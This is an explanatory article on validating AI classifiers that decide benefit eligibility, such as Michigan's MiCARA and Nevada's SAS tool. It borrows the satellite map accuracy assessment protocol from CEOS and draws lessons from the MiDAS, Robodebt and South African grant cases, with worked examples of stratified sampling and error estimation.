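# Validating AI classifiers that decide eligibility with the methods of map accuracy assessment

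## What an eligibility classifier is and how map makers check theirs

An eligibility classifier is software that sorts claims, people or land parcels into classes such as eligible and ineligible, or compliant and non-compliant, whether or not a person signs off on the result. A recent example is the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), which Michigan's Department of Health and Human Services uses on cases in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps). MiCARA uses AI and fixed rules to pick out likely mistakes before a caseworker approves a case. David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told a state Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that the department had done 17,500 such reviews in three months. According to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), the tool had caught more than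 $150,000 in potential payment errors in about 1,500 case reads. Blake points out in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that state officials have not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct case.

Without that rate, the $150,000 is hard to interpret. It is the value of the suspected errors that MiCARA flagged, some of which were probably not errors, and it leaves out the errors that MiCARA missed. To measure both kinds of mistake, people have to sample cases that the tool flagged and cases that it let through, and work out the correct result for each. No agency can check every case this way, which is why it needs the software. Remote sensing scientists, who make maps from satellite images, have the same problem on a much larger scale. They have spent decades working out how to judge millions of labels from a few hundred careful checks, and much of their procedure carries over to benefit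 claims.

### Where agencies use these tools

SNAP review tools have spread in 2026 mostly because states want to avoid new costs. Under the tax and spending law that Congress passed in 2025, most states with a payment error rate of 6 per cent or more will have to pay 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the cost of benefits, which the federal government used to cover in full. The national rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 per cent, and Michigan's was close to 10. Blake reports that 35 states could have to pay, based on the 2025 figures. The federal rate counts overpayments and underpayments but leaves out people whom a state wrongly turned away, so a state can lower its rate without wrongly turning away fewer people.

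Nevada has spent about $1 million on a product from the data company SAS. SAS says the software scores every active SNAP case each month for the likelihood that the payment is wrong, and caseworkers start with cases that have both a high likelihood of error and a large sum at stake. In the first two months, caseworkers found $130,000 in monthly overpayments. This is better evidence than Michigan's figure because staff investigated the cases before anyone totaled the money. But the figure presumably comes from cases the software ranked high, and SAS does not report how many of the cases staff opened were in order. Nevada has said that the system has led to no wrongful denials or delays.

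SAS also contrasts its product with older quality control, which estimates error rates from small samples and, in the company's view, does little to reduce them. Even when software scores and labels every case, an agency still needs people to work out a sample of cases independently to learn how accurate the labels are.

West Virginia has bought the same product for nearly $900,000 and expects it to be fully operational by early 2027. Florida's legislature set aside $4 million for machine learning to reduce the state's error rate. In August 2026, seven Democratic members of Congress questioned that choice, calling the technology "relatively unproven". Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes the systems that states are buying as untested.

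Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, may be next. The 2025 law requires many adults in the programme to show that they work, study or volunteer, and nearly 20 million people have cover through the part of Medicaid that the rule mainly affects. Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (2026) reports that six state agencies had committed to AI tools for these checks by September and 21 more were considering them. The checks were to start in January 2027. ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026) explains that in November the Trump administration let states put off denying benefits until July 1, with a deadline of December 11 to choose. States that take the delay must still work out who meets the requirement. In those states, the systems will label real cases for half a year while a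 wrong label need not end anyone's insurance, which gives validators a rare opportunity to test them.

Some of these systems make decisions, and others only flag cases. States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that Michigan's department insists its eligibility staff make every decision and use MiCARA to spot discrepancies. Starting in 2013, the state's earlier unemployment insurance system, MiDAS, automatically accused people of fraud, about 40,000 in its first two years. The agency demanded roughly five times what it had paid them in benefits. The state's auditor later reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and concluded that 93 per cent involved no fraud.

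The difference matters a lot to the person concerned, because a wrong flag from a tool like MiCARA should mean a delay and a request for more papers, provided that the caseworker does the job properly, whereas a wrong flag from MiDAS meant a debt. It matters less to the validator, since both kinds of tool label cases and the labels can be wrong. Caseworkers may also accept nearly everything the software suggests, which effectively makes its flags decisions. The law professor Michele Gilman raised this danger about Michigan's new tool. It is unclear from outside how much staff rely on MiCARA. The ACLU of Michigan's *ACLU Raises Concerns, Wants Answers About Michigan’s Use of AI* calls the tool's role "murky", and the civil rights group has filed a public records request for documents on how the tool works and on any false or unreliable output.

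### How a land cover map is made

A land cover map shows what is on the ground, such as forest, cropland, water or buildings. Its makers start from satellite images, which divide the land into small squares called pixels, often 10 or 30 metres across in recent global maps. They collect training data, a set of places whose land cover class they already know, and an algorithm learns which patterns in the images go with which class. The algorithm then labels every other pixel. At 30 metres, the Earth's land surface contains more than 160 billion pixels.

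Cloud platforms such as Google Earth Engine can now produce a map of the whole planet in hours, according to the University of Maryland's *Updated Guidelines Provide Roadmap for Reliable Land Cover*. Checking the map's labels is still slow and expensive. To establish what a pixel really contains, a trained interpreter has to study sharper images or somebody has to go there. In many cases the map makers must also buy commercial imagery and have several people repeat the work. Even the best-resourced global assessments check only some tens of thousands of places, a tiny share of the total.

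A benefits agency has far fewer cases than a map has pixels, but it faces the same problem. The classifier labels every case with almost no work, while a full review of one claim means going through pay stubs, rent and household members line by line. Knezek told the Michigan senators that his department could manually review only a relatively small number of cases. A caseload, like a map, can look convincing and be wrong. Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* that maps are now so easy to produce, partly because of AI, that map makers can market them on their looks without anyone having measured the errors.

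### The CEOS protocol

Tyukavina and colleagues wrote that document for the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), which coordinates the Earth-observing missions of the world's space agencies. It replaces guidelines from 2006, when satellite archives were mostly closed and many map makers checked their work against whatever reference points they had. The revision took three years. A draft went out for comment in August 2024, and the first full version appeared in September 2025. The CEOS working group on calibration and validation endorsed version 1.1 in November 2025.

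Volunteers from universities and research agencies produced the protocol, which has no legal force. It is respected because many of the field's leading methodologists worked on it and because of the role its standards play in scientific publishing. CEOS sorts assessments into four stages. At stage 1, a map maker compares the map with a few places, chosen in any way. Stage 2 requires a random sample, typically of more than 30 places, and a peer-reviewed publication. Stage 3, which Tyukavina and colleagues recommend for every new global map, also requires map makers to follow agreed good practice throughout and state how precise the accuracy figures are. A map reaches stage 4 when its makers repeat the assessment for new releases. Based on what Michigan officials had disclosed by late 2026, MiCARA would not reach stage 1.

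Map makers often fall short of their own standard. Of the twelve recent global maps that Tyukavina and colleagues list, only three clearly come with a complete public set of reference data, so outsiders cannot repeat most of the checks. The protocol's recommendations are agreed aims, and following them is fairly expensive. They include spending at least 30 per cent of a mapping project's budget on the assessment and starting to plan it before anyone makes the map.

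Under the protocol, a map without any accuracy assessment is "just a prototype or an untested hypothesis", and nobody should use it as a source of information. MiCARA may turn out to be very accurate, but neither a claimant nor a legislator can tell. Agencies rarely follow this rule, which would require them to measure a classifier's errors before acting on its labels.

The assessment has three parts. The sampling design sets which pixels, or which claims, the validators will check. The response design sets how they determine the right answer for each. In the analysis, they compare those answers with the classifier's labels, estimate how often the labels are wrong, and report how precise the estimates are. Each part depends on the one before it. Careful analysis does little to correct a sample made up of cases people complained about, and a random sample is of little use if the reviewers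 are no more reliable than the classifier.

### The same terms on a caseload

The running example is an invented agency whose classifier has labelled all 100,000 claims for a benefit. The 10,000 claims it labels ineligible are **flagged**, and the 90,000 it labels eligible are **passed**. Real tools use "flag" more loosely (a flag from MiCARA may concern the amount of a payment rather than the right to one), but a single meaning keeps the arithmetic simple. The map makers' terms translate as follows.

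| On a map | In a caseload |
|---|---|
| Pixel | Claim |
| Land class, such as forest or cropland | Eligibility class: eligible or ineligible |
| Map label | Classifier's label: flagged or passed |
| Field visit, or expert study of sharper images | Full review of the claim by a trained person |
| Area of a class | Number of claims in a class |

In a **probability sample**, the agency selects cases at random, every case in the caseload has some chance of selection, and the agency knows that chance for each case it selects. A **stratum** is one of the non-overlapping groups into which the agency divides all its cases before it samples. The flagged and the passed claims make two natural strata. Only a tenth of claims are flagged, so the agency samples each stratum separately to make sure it gets enough flagged claims. **Design-based inference** means drawing conclusions about all 100,000 claims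 from the known chances of selection, without assuming a model of how errors arise. The alternative, model-based inference, can work without a probability sample, but its conclusions depend on how good the model is.

For each sampled claim, the agency needs a **reference label**, the best available answer, which reviewers reach by a better process than the classifier's. Tyukavina and colleagues avoid the common term "ground truth" because reference labels contain errors too, even when someone has visited the mapped location. The term suits benefit claims no better, since experienced reviewers can disagree about the same file. The **response design** is the set of written rules reviewers follow to reach a reference label, such as which documents they consult and what happens when two reviewers disagree.

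Once the agency has both labels, it can draw up an **error table**, also known as a confusion matrix, which cross-tabulates the classifier's labels against the reference labels. For two classes it has four cells, two for claims the classifier labeled correctly and two for claims it labeled incorrectly. A **commission error** is a case put in a class where it does not belong. An **omission error** is a case left out of the class where it belongs. Every wrong label is both kinds of error. For example, an eligible claim that the classifier flags is a commission error for the class "ineligible" and an omission error for the class "eligible".

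Two rates summarise the table for each class. **User's accuracy**, called precision in machine learning, is the share of the cases the classifier put in a class that really belong there. **Producer's accuracy**, called recall, is the share of the cases truly belonging to a class that the classifier put there. The names come from maps. A map's user wants to know whether a spot marked as forest will have trees, while its producer wants to know how much of the forest the map shows. Among the 22,000 cases the auditor reviewed, MiDAS had a user's accuracy of 7 per cent for the class "fraud". The review can't give the producer's accuracy of MiDAS because it covered only findings of fraud, not any fraud the system had missed.

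Errors also distort totals. The **counted total** is the number of cases the classifier put in a class, here 10,000 ineligible claims. The **corrected total** is the agency's estimate of how many cases belong in the class, made after measuring the classifier's errors. The two totals can differ widely, and errors in the larger group usually account for most of the difference. Each percentage point of error is 100 claims in the flagged group but 900 in the passed group.

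The **standard error** measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. If an agency estimates user's accuracy at 80 per cent, with a standard error of 2 percentage points, it can report a range of roughly 76 to 84 per cent.

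## Deciding what is being checked: the cases, the unit and the rule

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. If a validator samples from the wrong set of cases, or checks them against the wrong rule, the interval can be narrow while the estimate is useless, and a larger sample will narrow the interval without correcting the mistake. Before sampling, the validator therefore has to decide which cases the results will describe, what counts as one case, which legal rule gives the right answer, and whether to check the software's flag, the caseworker's decision or both.

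### Claims paid, denied, withdrawn and never made

The population is the full set of cases that the results describe. Claims in payment are the easiest to include, because the agency has a current file and can reach the person. But by checking them, the validator can find only payments to people who do not qualify. The validator has to include denied claims to find eligible people whom the agency turned away.

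Withdrawn claims are easy to overlook. Some people give up when a flag leads to a request for more documents. Suppose 1,000 of the running example's 10,000 flagged claimants withdraw, and 500 of them were eligible. If the agency leaves out withdrawn claims, 500 wrong flags disappear from its figures and the classifier looks better. The agency can avoid this by counting every claim the classifier labelled in a given period, whatever happened to it afterwards.

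Claims the developer used for training belong in the population too. Tyukavina and colleagues point out that if an assessment leaves out training areas, its results are valid only for the rest of the map. Training claims can be sampled as long as reviewers work out their reference labels afresh.

An agency's files don't include eligible people who never applied. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant gives an idea of how many there can be. The grant pays R370 a month (about $23) to adults under 60 with little or no income, and automated checks decide who gets it. The government estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes below the limit, according to *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, a High Court judgment on the grant's rules (Twala, 2025). In March 2023, 14 million people applied and the agency approved 8.3 million. Even if every applicant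 was eligible, 4.3 million people in the target group did not apply. If the software made no mistakes on the applications it received, the grant still reached only about 45 per cent of the group.

The same judgment shows how little applications alone can reveal about eligible people who do not apply. In April 2022 the government lowered the income limit and made people apply online. Within a month, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, but the approval rate stayed at 69 per cent. Some of the people who stopped applying no longer qualified, so the drop is not a count of errors. An agency needs a household survey or something similar to estimate how many eligible people are missing from its claims. Without one, it should state that its accuracy figures cover only claims.

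### The unit and the date

One case may be a person, a household, a claim or a payment period. The choice should follow the law. SNAP assesses households month by month, while the South African grant goes to individuals. Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known example of software using a different unit from the one in the law.

Australians on welfare benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. From 2015, the government compared these reports with yearly income figures from the tax office. Its software spread the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights and treated a mismatch as a sign of overpayment. People who could not produce old payslips to disprove the average often received a debt notice.

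A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the rest, and she reports every fortnight correctly. Her yearly income is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Earned and reported | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Apparent mistake in her report | $1,000 too high | $1,000 too low |

The average differs from all 26 of her correct reports, and the two kinds of mismatch do not cancel out. Suppose for simplicity that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. In the 13 fortnights when she was out of work, she correctly received the full amount, but the averaged income would have reduced each payment by $450, creating a debt of $5,850. In the fortnights when she was working, she earned too much to receive anything, so there is no underpayment to offset the debt.

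The tax office's yearly figure was right, so a validator who compared the software's income figure for each person and year with tax records would have found no errors in this case. Checking each fortnight would have shown that every fortnightly figure was wrong. The software did only simple arithmetic, but a sophisticated model given the same yearly totals could not have determined when she worked either. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019 and agreed the next year to repay about A$720 million. In 2023 a royal commission, a type of public inquiry, concluded that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

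In map accuracy assessment, the map label and the reference label must describe the same piece of ground at the same date. In maps with pixels of 100 metres or more, one pixel often contains several kinds of land, and Tyukavina and colleagues call for finer images to work out the share of each. A single figure for a year of casual work similarly hides variation within the year. Tyukavina and colleagues also warn that short-lived changes, such as floods, are the hardest to check, because this requires an image from the right days. Reviewers of a benefit claim likewise need payslips and household details for the period that the decision covered, however long ago it was.

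Outdated data was also a problem in South Africa. Both sides in the court case accepted that the government databases used to vet applicants were unreliable because officials did not update them regularly. People still appeared in the records for student aid or unemployment insurance after they had left those schemes. The applicants in the case cited a 2021 report by SALDRU, a research unit, which estimated that the checks wrongly rejected 35 per cent of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. SALDRU inferred this from the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs. Nobody had reviewed a random sample of rejections, so the figure is a reason for concern rather than a measured error rate.

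### The legal rule

Software can check the right person and the right month and still measure the wrong thing. The South African grant is for people with "insufficient means", which the regulations define as having no income or financial support, with a limit of R624 a month. To test this, the agency asked banks how much money had gone into an applicant's account that month, and the system rejected the application if the total was above R624.

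A deposit may be a temporary loan or money received for somebody else rather than income, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley notes in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). An unemployed woman whose brother sends her R700 to buy shoes for his children fails the bank test. In January 2025 Twala ruled that income means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and that financial support means regular money the person has a legal right to receive. Under those definitions the woman has neither income nor financial support, so she qualifies.

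The bank test could score close to 100 per cent if the validator's reference label is "deposits above R624", yet be wrong about a great many people on the court's definition. The National Treasury told the court that leaving out loans and gifts would add as much as R60 billion a year to the cost of the grant, whose budget for 2024/25 was R33.6 billion. The Treasury also argued that no other method could prove people's means as reliably. Even if that is true of deposits, it does not answer the objection that deposits are the wrong thing to count.

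The question comes up in forest mapping too. When a company fells a stand of trees and replants it, the land has lost its forest if "forest" means tree cover, but not if it means land in use for forestry. Satellite images are enough to check tree cover, but they cannot show what the owner intends to do with the land, just as a bank total cannot show why somebody sent the money.

The law on the grant is still unsettled. The government appealed, which suspended the ruling, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. According to Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, the court had not given judgment by 25 November. About 8 million people receive the grant in the meantime. Daily Maverick (2026) reports that the agency has contracts with six banks to carry out means tests until the end of July 2027.

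A validator in this position should have reviewers record the facts behind each label: who sent each deposit, why, and whether it comes regularly. They can then label the same sample under whichever definition the court adopts. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a team that did something similar to compare three maps with different definitions. It translated the classes in one reference dataset to match each map.

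### The flag or the final decision

Where staff make the final decision, both the classifier's flags and the staff's decisions need checking. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 100 eligible claims and caseworkers catch 60 of them. The software made 100 mistakes and the agency made 40. An agency that measures only flags will overstate the harm to claimants, and one that measures only final decisions can't tell whether the software is accurate or staff are correcting its mistakes. Staff can also introduce errors by overruling correct flags. The validator needs both outputs for the same sampled claims and can judge them against one reference label per claim.

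This works only if the agency keeps the original flag. If a caseworker's correction overwrites it, the software will look as accurate as the caseworker in the record.

Validators should measure how much staff improve the result rather than assume that they do. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on waiting times in SNAP, mentions a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. The chatbots' value to the agency therefore depends on their accuracy, and probably also on whether staff can tell when they are wrong.

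Appeals are a poor substitute for either check. In South Africa the bank check was fully automated and overrode the databases when the two disagreed. Rejected applicants could appeal but could not submit new evidence, so someone whose deposit was a loan had no way to prove it. A low success rate for such appeals does not show that the rejections were right.

### Why a test score is not an accuracy assessment

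Developers usually train a classifier on some cases with known answers and hold others back to test it. The score on the held-back cases helps them choose between models and adjust settings, but Tyukavina and colleagues stress that this score is not an accuracy assessment of the finished map. The model's own estimate of its certainty is not an accuracy assessment either.

There are two main reasons not to test a classifier on held-back training data. Training data need not be a random sample, so the held-back part need not resemble the full set of cases. Any errors in the training labels are also likely to be in the test labels. If caseworkers used to count gifts as income by mistake, a classifier trained on their old decisions will learn to do the same, and a test against the held-back decisions will count this as correct. The protocol allows map makers to use held-back data when the whole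 training set is a probability sample, but advises against it because the estimated accuracy will probably be too high.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a classifier catches 90 per cent of ineligible claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of eligible ones. The developer tests it on 1,000 ineligible and 1,000 eligible claims. It flags 900 of the first group and 50 of the second, so about 95 per cent of its flags are correct. An agency then runs the same classifier on 2,000 claims, of which only 100 are ineligible. It flags 90 of those and 95 eligible claims, so fewer than half of its flags are correct. The developer's 95 per cent is therefore almost useless for predicting how many of the agency's flags will be wrong.

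### Tests of language models on benefit rules

Several recent tests have measured how well large language models, the technology behind chatbots like ChatGPT, answer questions about benefit rules. The most extensive on SNAP is *Public Benefits Bench*, from Vals AI, a company that compares AI models. Its testers wrote 459 question scenarios, and policy experts validated about seven criteria for a good answer to each. Published scores are based on a random sample of 230 questions. On 12 October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, met 76.9 per cent of the criteria, compared with 68.1 per cent for the best model in June.

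This is a test of advice, in which the models explain the rules to a simulated claimant rather than label real claims. The 76.9 per cent is the share of criteria met, so an answer can meet six of seven and miss the one that decides whether the household qualifies. The questions lean towards common problems and are not a random sample of claims. Another AI model marks the answers, and it agreed with the experts on about 81 per cent of the criteria they both marked. Scores also depend heavily on the set-up, and a state agency's own system would have a different one. In June, models averaged 28 per cent when they had to answer at once without searching the web, and 58 per cent when they could search and ask follow-up questions.

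*Confidently Wrong* (2026) comes closer to an eligibility decision. It compared eight language models' answers on whether a person was eligible with those of a program that applies written rules exactly. On the English-language requirement for British citizenship, every leading model tested got every case right, while GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, scored 48.8 per cent. This is good evidence that strong models can apply a fairly simple written rule to stated facts, though it covers only one requirement in isolation. It does not test whether the facts in a real file are complete or up to date, which is where the South African databases failed.

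*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) used 100 benefit questions to test whether a model's answer about eligibility depends on who the user appears to be, which an average score would not show. In *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025), GPT-4o had to work out which of several overlapping benefits a user qualified for. It scored 35.7 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines user's and producer's accuracy, but much stronger models have since replaced it.

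These tests are useful for choosing a model, and a poor score is a good reason to reject one. But an agency cannot tell from a high score how many of its own claims the software will label wrongly, because none of the test cases came from its caseload.

### Measuring again where the classifier is used

A vendor could report 95 per cent accuracy nationally even if accuracy were 70 per cent in a state with 2 per cent of the cases, because that state would lower the national figure by just half a point. Tyukavina and colleagues therefore advise caution with maps that have only a global accuracy figure. They encourage anyone using such a map for one country or region to run a standard accuracy assessment there, with enough sampled places to give a precise estimate.

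Agencies that decide benefits have an extra reason to do this, because the correct decision for the same applicant can depend on the state. Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* notes that 37 states and Washington, DC do not apply a limit on savings and other assets to most SNAP applicants. A classifier trained on cases from one of them could approve people whom a state with the limit must reject. States also have different databases and different shares of ineligible claims, and a difference in that share alone can change how many flags are correct.

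It is harder to say how much accuracy really varies between states. On the *Public Benefits Bench*, average scores for individual states ranged from about 40 to 85 per cent, but with only about five questions per state, much of that spread could be chance. An agency that wants to know its own accuracy figure has to measure it.

Local checks should also cover the difficult cases, which a good overall figure can hide. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a comparison of several global maps of surface water. All of them were between 98 and 100 per cent accurate overall. Along shorelines and river banks, where water is hard to map, their accuracy ranged from 74 to 89 per cent. In a caseload, the equivalent of a shoreline might be self-employed people or households whose members come and go. Two vendors with almost the same headline figure may differ most on exactly those claims. (Accuracy for particular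 groups of people raises further questions, which belong with the reporting of errors.)

### Planning and paying for the check

Agencies can borrow the CEOS advice to plan the assessment early and reserve at least 30 per cent of the budget for it (the 2006 guidelines suggested a third). This money should be separate from the budget for training data, partly because different people should do the assessment and prepare the training data where possible.

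For an agency that pays $1 million for software, as Nevada did, a validation budget of 30 per cent of the total would add about $430,000. If a full review of one claim costs $200, which is only a guess, that would pay for more than 2,000 reviews. The percentage is only a rule of thumb from mapping. The number of reviews needed depends mainly on how precise the answer has to be and hardly at all on the size of the caseload, so a large state could spend a smaller share and still get a good answer, while a small county might need to spend a larger one.

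The advice to plan early applies more strictly to agencies than the percentage does. Makers of historical maps often have to check their work against the same satellite images they used to make it, because no sharper ones exist from that time. An agency that starts planning validation a year after launch has a similar problem, because by then claimants have moved or thrown away their payslips, and the software may have overwritten its first labels. The purchase contract can prevent some of this by requiring the vendor to store every claim's original label, the date and the data that the software used.

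## Drawing the sample of cases to check

The easiest claims to review are those that staff already have open, such as flagged claims, complaints and appeals. An agency could review thousands of them and learn almost nothing about the claims its classifier wrongly passed, because those hardly ever reach a reviewer. A probability sample covers those claims too, because every claim has a known, nonzero chance of selection. In *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change*, a standard guide for map makers, Olofsson, Foody and colleagues (2013) find it hard to imagine rigorous research without known chances of selection.

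### What Michigan learned from reviewing flags

Michigan's unemployment agency eventually reviewed more than 60,000 fraud findings from MiDAS but still could not say how much fraud the system had missed. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported 53,633 flagged cases between late 2013 and mid-2015. The well-known error rate of 93 per cent comes from the first 22,427 cases the state re-examined. The Associated Press (2017) reported in January that the state had overturned 20,965 of these and upheld 1,462. A later Associated Press report (2017) made clear that the computer alone had handled those cases, so the 93 per cent rate does not apply to all of the system's flags.

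In August 2017, the agency finished reviewing every unappealed fraud penalty from the period. According to the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), it reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44 per cent of another 22,589 that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator. Overall, it reversed about 70 per cent of the findings.

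The fall from 93 to 85 per cent shows the danger of reviewing whichever cases come first. If the first 22,427 cases were among the 40,195, which seems likely, the error rate in the rest was about 74 per cent. The first batch was not a random sample, so its error rate could not safely be applied to the cases still waiting.

In most of the reversed cases, claimants had received benefits they did not qualify for but had not meant to deceive anyone, so MiDAS was wrong about fraud but may have been right about the overpayment. In others, an employer had reported wages by the quarter, and the claimant had not earned them in the weeks of the claim, which is close to the mistake in Robodebt.

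Appeals covered even less, resolving about 5,000 of the fraud cases, or roughly 7 per cent. Michigan's auditor general found that appeals upheld the computer's fraud finding only 8 per cent of the time. People can appeal only if they know about the accusation, so this is weaker confirmation of the 93 per cent than it looks. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes Teddy Broe, who missed the agency's notices because it had sent them to an online account he no longer used. Penalties and interest came to more than $8,000, and the agency rejected his appeal as too late before deciding in his favour. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) concerns the lawsuit that he and others brought.

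People a classifier wrongly passes have even less reason to appeal, because the mistake is in their favour. They therefore have almost no chance of entering a sample of appeals.

### Verification bias and selective labels

Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. Doctors send most patients with a positive screening test for a biopsy, but few of those with a negative one. If researchers judge the test only on patients who had a biopsy, it appears to miss fewer cancers than it does, because most patients with a negative result were never checked.

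The same thing happens in the running example. Suppose that 6,000 of the 10,000 flagged claims and 900 of the 90,000 passed claims are ineligible. The agency reviews every flagged claim, plus 900 passed claims about which it has received tips, and finds that 90 of those 900 are ineligible. The classifier seems to have caught 6,000 of 6,090 ineligible claims, or 98.5 per cent, when it really caught 6,000 of 6,900, or 87 per cent. Scaling up from the tips does not help, because one in ten of the claims reviewed on tips was ineligible, which would suggest 9,000 missed claims instead of 900.

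Statisticians can correct for verification bias if some patients with each test result have a biopsy and the chance of having one depends only on the result. An agency can meet both conditions by checking a random sample of flagged claims and a random sample of passed claims.

Machine learning researchers describe a related problem called selective labels, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. A judge who releases a defendant on bail finds out whether that person returns to court, but nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done. Benefit agencies are in a better position, because a reviewer can usually still establish whether a denied applicant had income last March. But if an agency doesn't check, and trains its next classifier only on claims that investigators opened, the new version will learn little about the kinds of error the old one missed.

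US unemployment insurance has a sample that avoids both problems. Each week, every state draws random payments and random denials for investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. The payment sample began in 1988 and the denial sample in 2001, so Michigan was drawing both while MiDAS was in use. Some sampled payments must have gone to people MiDAS had not flagged. Investigators record any fraud they find, so matching their findings to MiDAS's labels could have given a rough estimate of the fraud it missed.

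The denial sample reveals mistakes that appeals would rarely uncover. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief for the advocacy group National Employment Law Project, reports that 10 to 15 per cent of denials have been improper in most years since 2011.

### Four ways to draw a sample

In a **simple random sample**, a computer picks 600 of the 100,000 claims, and every claim has the same chance of being picked. The agency can later add or remove claims at random, and the sample will still be a simple random one. But only about 60 of the 600 will be flagged claims, which is too few to learn much about them.

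In a **systematic sample**, the agency puts the claims in order, picks a random starting point and takes every 166th claim. If the claims are in date order, the sample covers the whole year evenly. The unemployment programme samples this way, using random starting numbers from the Department of Labor. A regular pattern in the file can make the sample unrepresentative. If offices sent in batches of 166 claims with the simplest first, every sampled claim would come from the same place in its batch. Tyukavina and colleagues consider such a coincidence very unlikely. A more common problem is that the usual formulas only approximate the standard error of a systematic sample, and generally overestimate it.

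In a **stratified sample**, the agency draws separately from each stratum, so it can review as many flagged claims as it needs. Both the CEOS protocol and Olofsson and colleagues recommend stratified random sampling as the general-purpose design.

In a **cluster sample**, the agency picks whole groups, such as local offices, and reviews all or some of the claims in each. This saves money if reviewers have to travel or if each office holds its own paper files. But claims from one office tend to resemble each other, since the same staff handle them and the applicants work for the same local employers, so each extra claim from that office adds less information. To account for this, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per office and ρ is the similarity of claims within an office, from 0 for none to 1 for identical. With 30 claims from each of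 20 offices and a ρ of only 0.05, the divisor is 2.45, so the 600 reviews give about as much information as 245 independent ones. Olofsson and colleagues cite an extreme case from European land cover, in which a block of 10 by 10 kilometres gave no more information than 25 separate points. Where files are digital, clusters probably save too little to justify the lost information.

Reviewers who use clusters still have to compare labels claim by claim. An office with 50 wrong flags and 50 missed claims would appear to have no errors if the agency compared only the office's totals.

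The choice of unit also affects the chances of selection. The unemployment programme samples weeks of payment, so a person paid for 26 weeks has 26 chances of selection and someone paid for two weeks has two. The Department of Labor therefore warns that conclusions about claimants can be biased unless analysts weight for these unequal chances.

### Using the classifier's own labels to divide the sample

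Using the classifier's labels to help choose the claims that will test it is not circular, because the labels determine only how many claims the agency draws from each group. Within each group, flagged or passed, every claim has the same chance of selection. The reviewed claims therefore represent their own group fairly, and the agency knows exactly how large each group is.

Suppose the agency reviews 300 flagged and 300 passed claims and finds 180 ineligible claims in the flagged group and three in the passed group. Each reviewed flagged claim represents 33.3 claims (10,000 flagged claims divided by 300), and each reviewed passed claim represents 300. The estimate is 180 × 33.3 plus 3 × 300, or 6,900 ineligible claims, which is 6.9 per cent of the caseload. Without the weights, the estimate would be 183 of 600, or 30.5 per cent. Using the classifier's labels as strata does not bias the estimate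 as long as the weights are applied.

The weighted estimate is right on average however bad the classifier is. If the classifier flagged claims at random, roughly equal shares of the flagged and passed groups would be ineligible, and stratifying by its decisions would not make the estimate more precise.

The strata are fixed once the agency has drawn the sample. If the vendor then releases a new version of the classifier that labels some claims differently, the agency can test it on the same reviewed claims, but each claim must keep the weight from the original draw.

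### Dividing 600 reviews

The standard error of a stratified estimate of a proportion is

SE = √( Σ W² × p(1 − p) / (n − 1) )

where, for each stratum, W is its share of all claims, p is the proportion of its claims that are ineligible and n is the number of reviews. The symbol Σ means adding up the results for all strata. Before the reviews, p has to be a guess. The running example assumes 60 per cent for flagged claims and 1 per cent for passed claims.

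With 300 reviews in each group, the flagged group adds 0.1² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 299, or about 0.000008, to the variance, and the passed group adds 0.9² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 299, or about 0.000027. The standard error is the square root of their sum, 0.0059, or 590 claims out of 100,000.

The table compares this split with two others. Proportional allocation assigns reviews to each group in proportion to its size. Optimal allocation, which minimises the standard error of the total, assigns them in proportion to W × √(p(1 − p)), so a group gets more reviews if it is large or if its claims are mixed. The last three columns show standard errors.

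| Reviews (flagged / passed) | Total ineligible claims (6,900 expected) | Ineligible share of flagged claims (60% expected) | Missed ineligible claims (900 expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 540, proportional | 745 | 6.4 points | 386 |
| 300 / 300, equal | 590 | 2.8 points | 518 |
| 212 / 388, optimal | 567 | 3.4 points | 455 |

A simple random sample of 600, analysed without strata, would give a standard error of about 1,036 for the total. Even proportional allocation would give a much smaller standard error, and the agency can get most of that reduction from a simple random sample by weighting the flagged and passed claims to their known totals.

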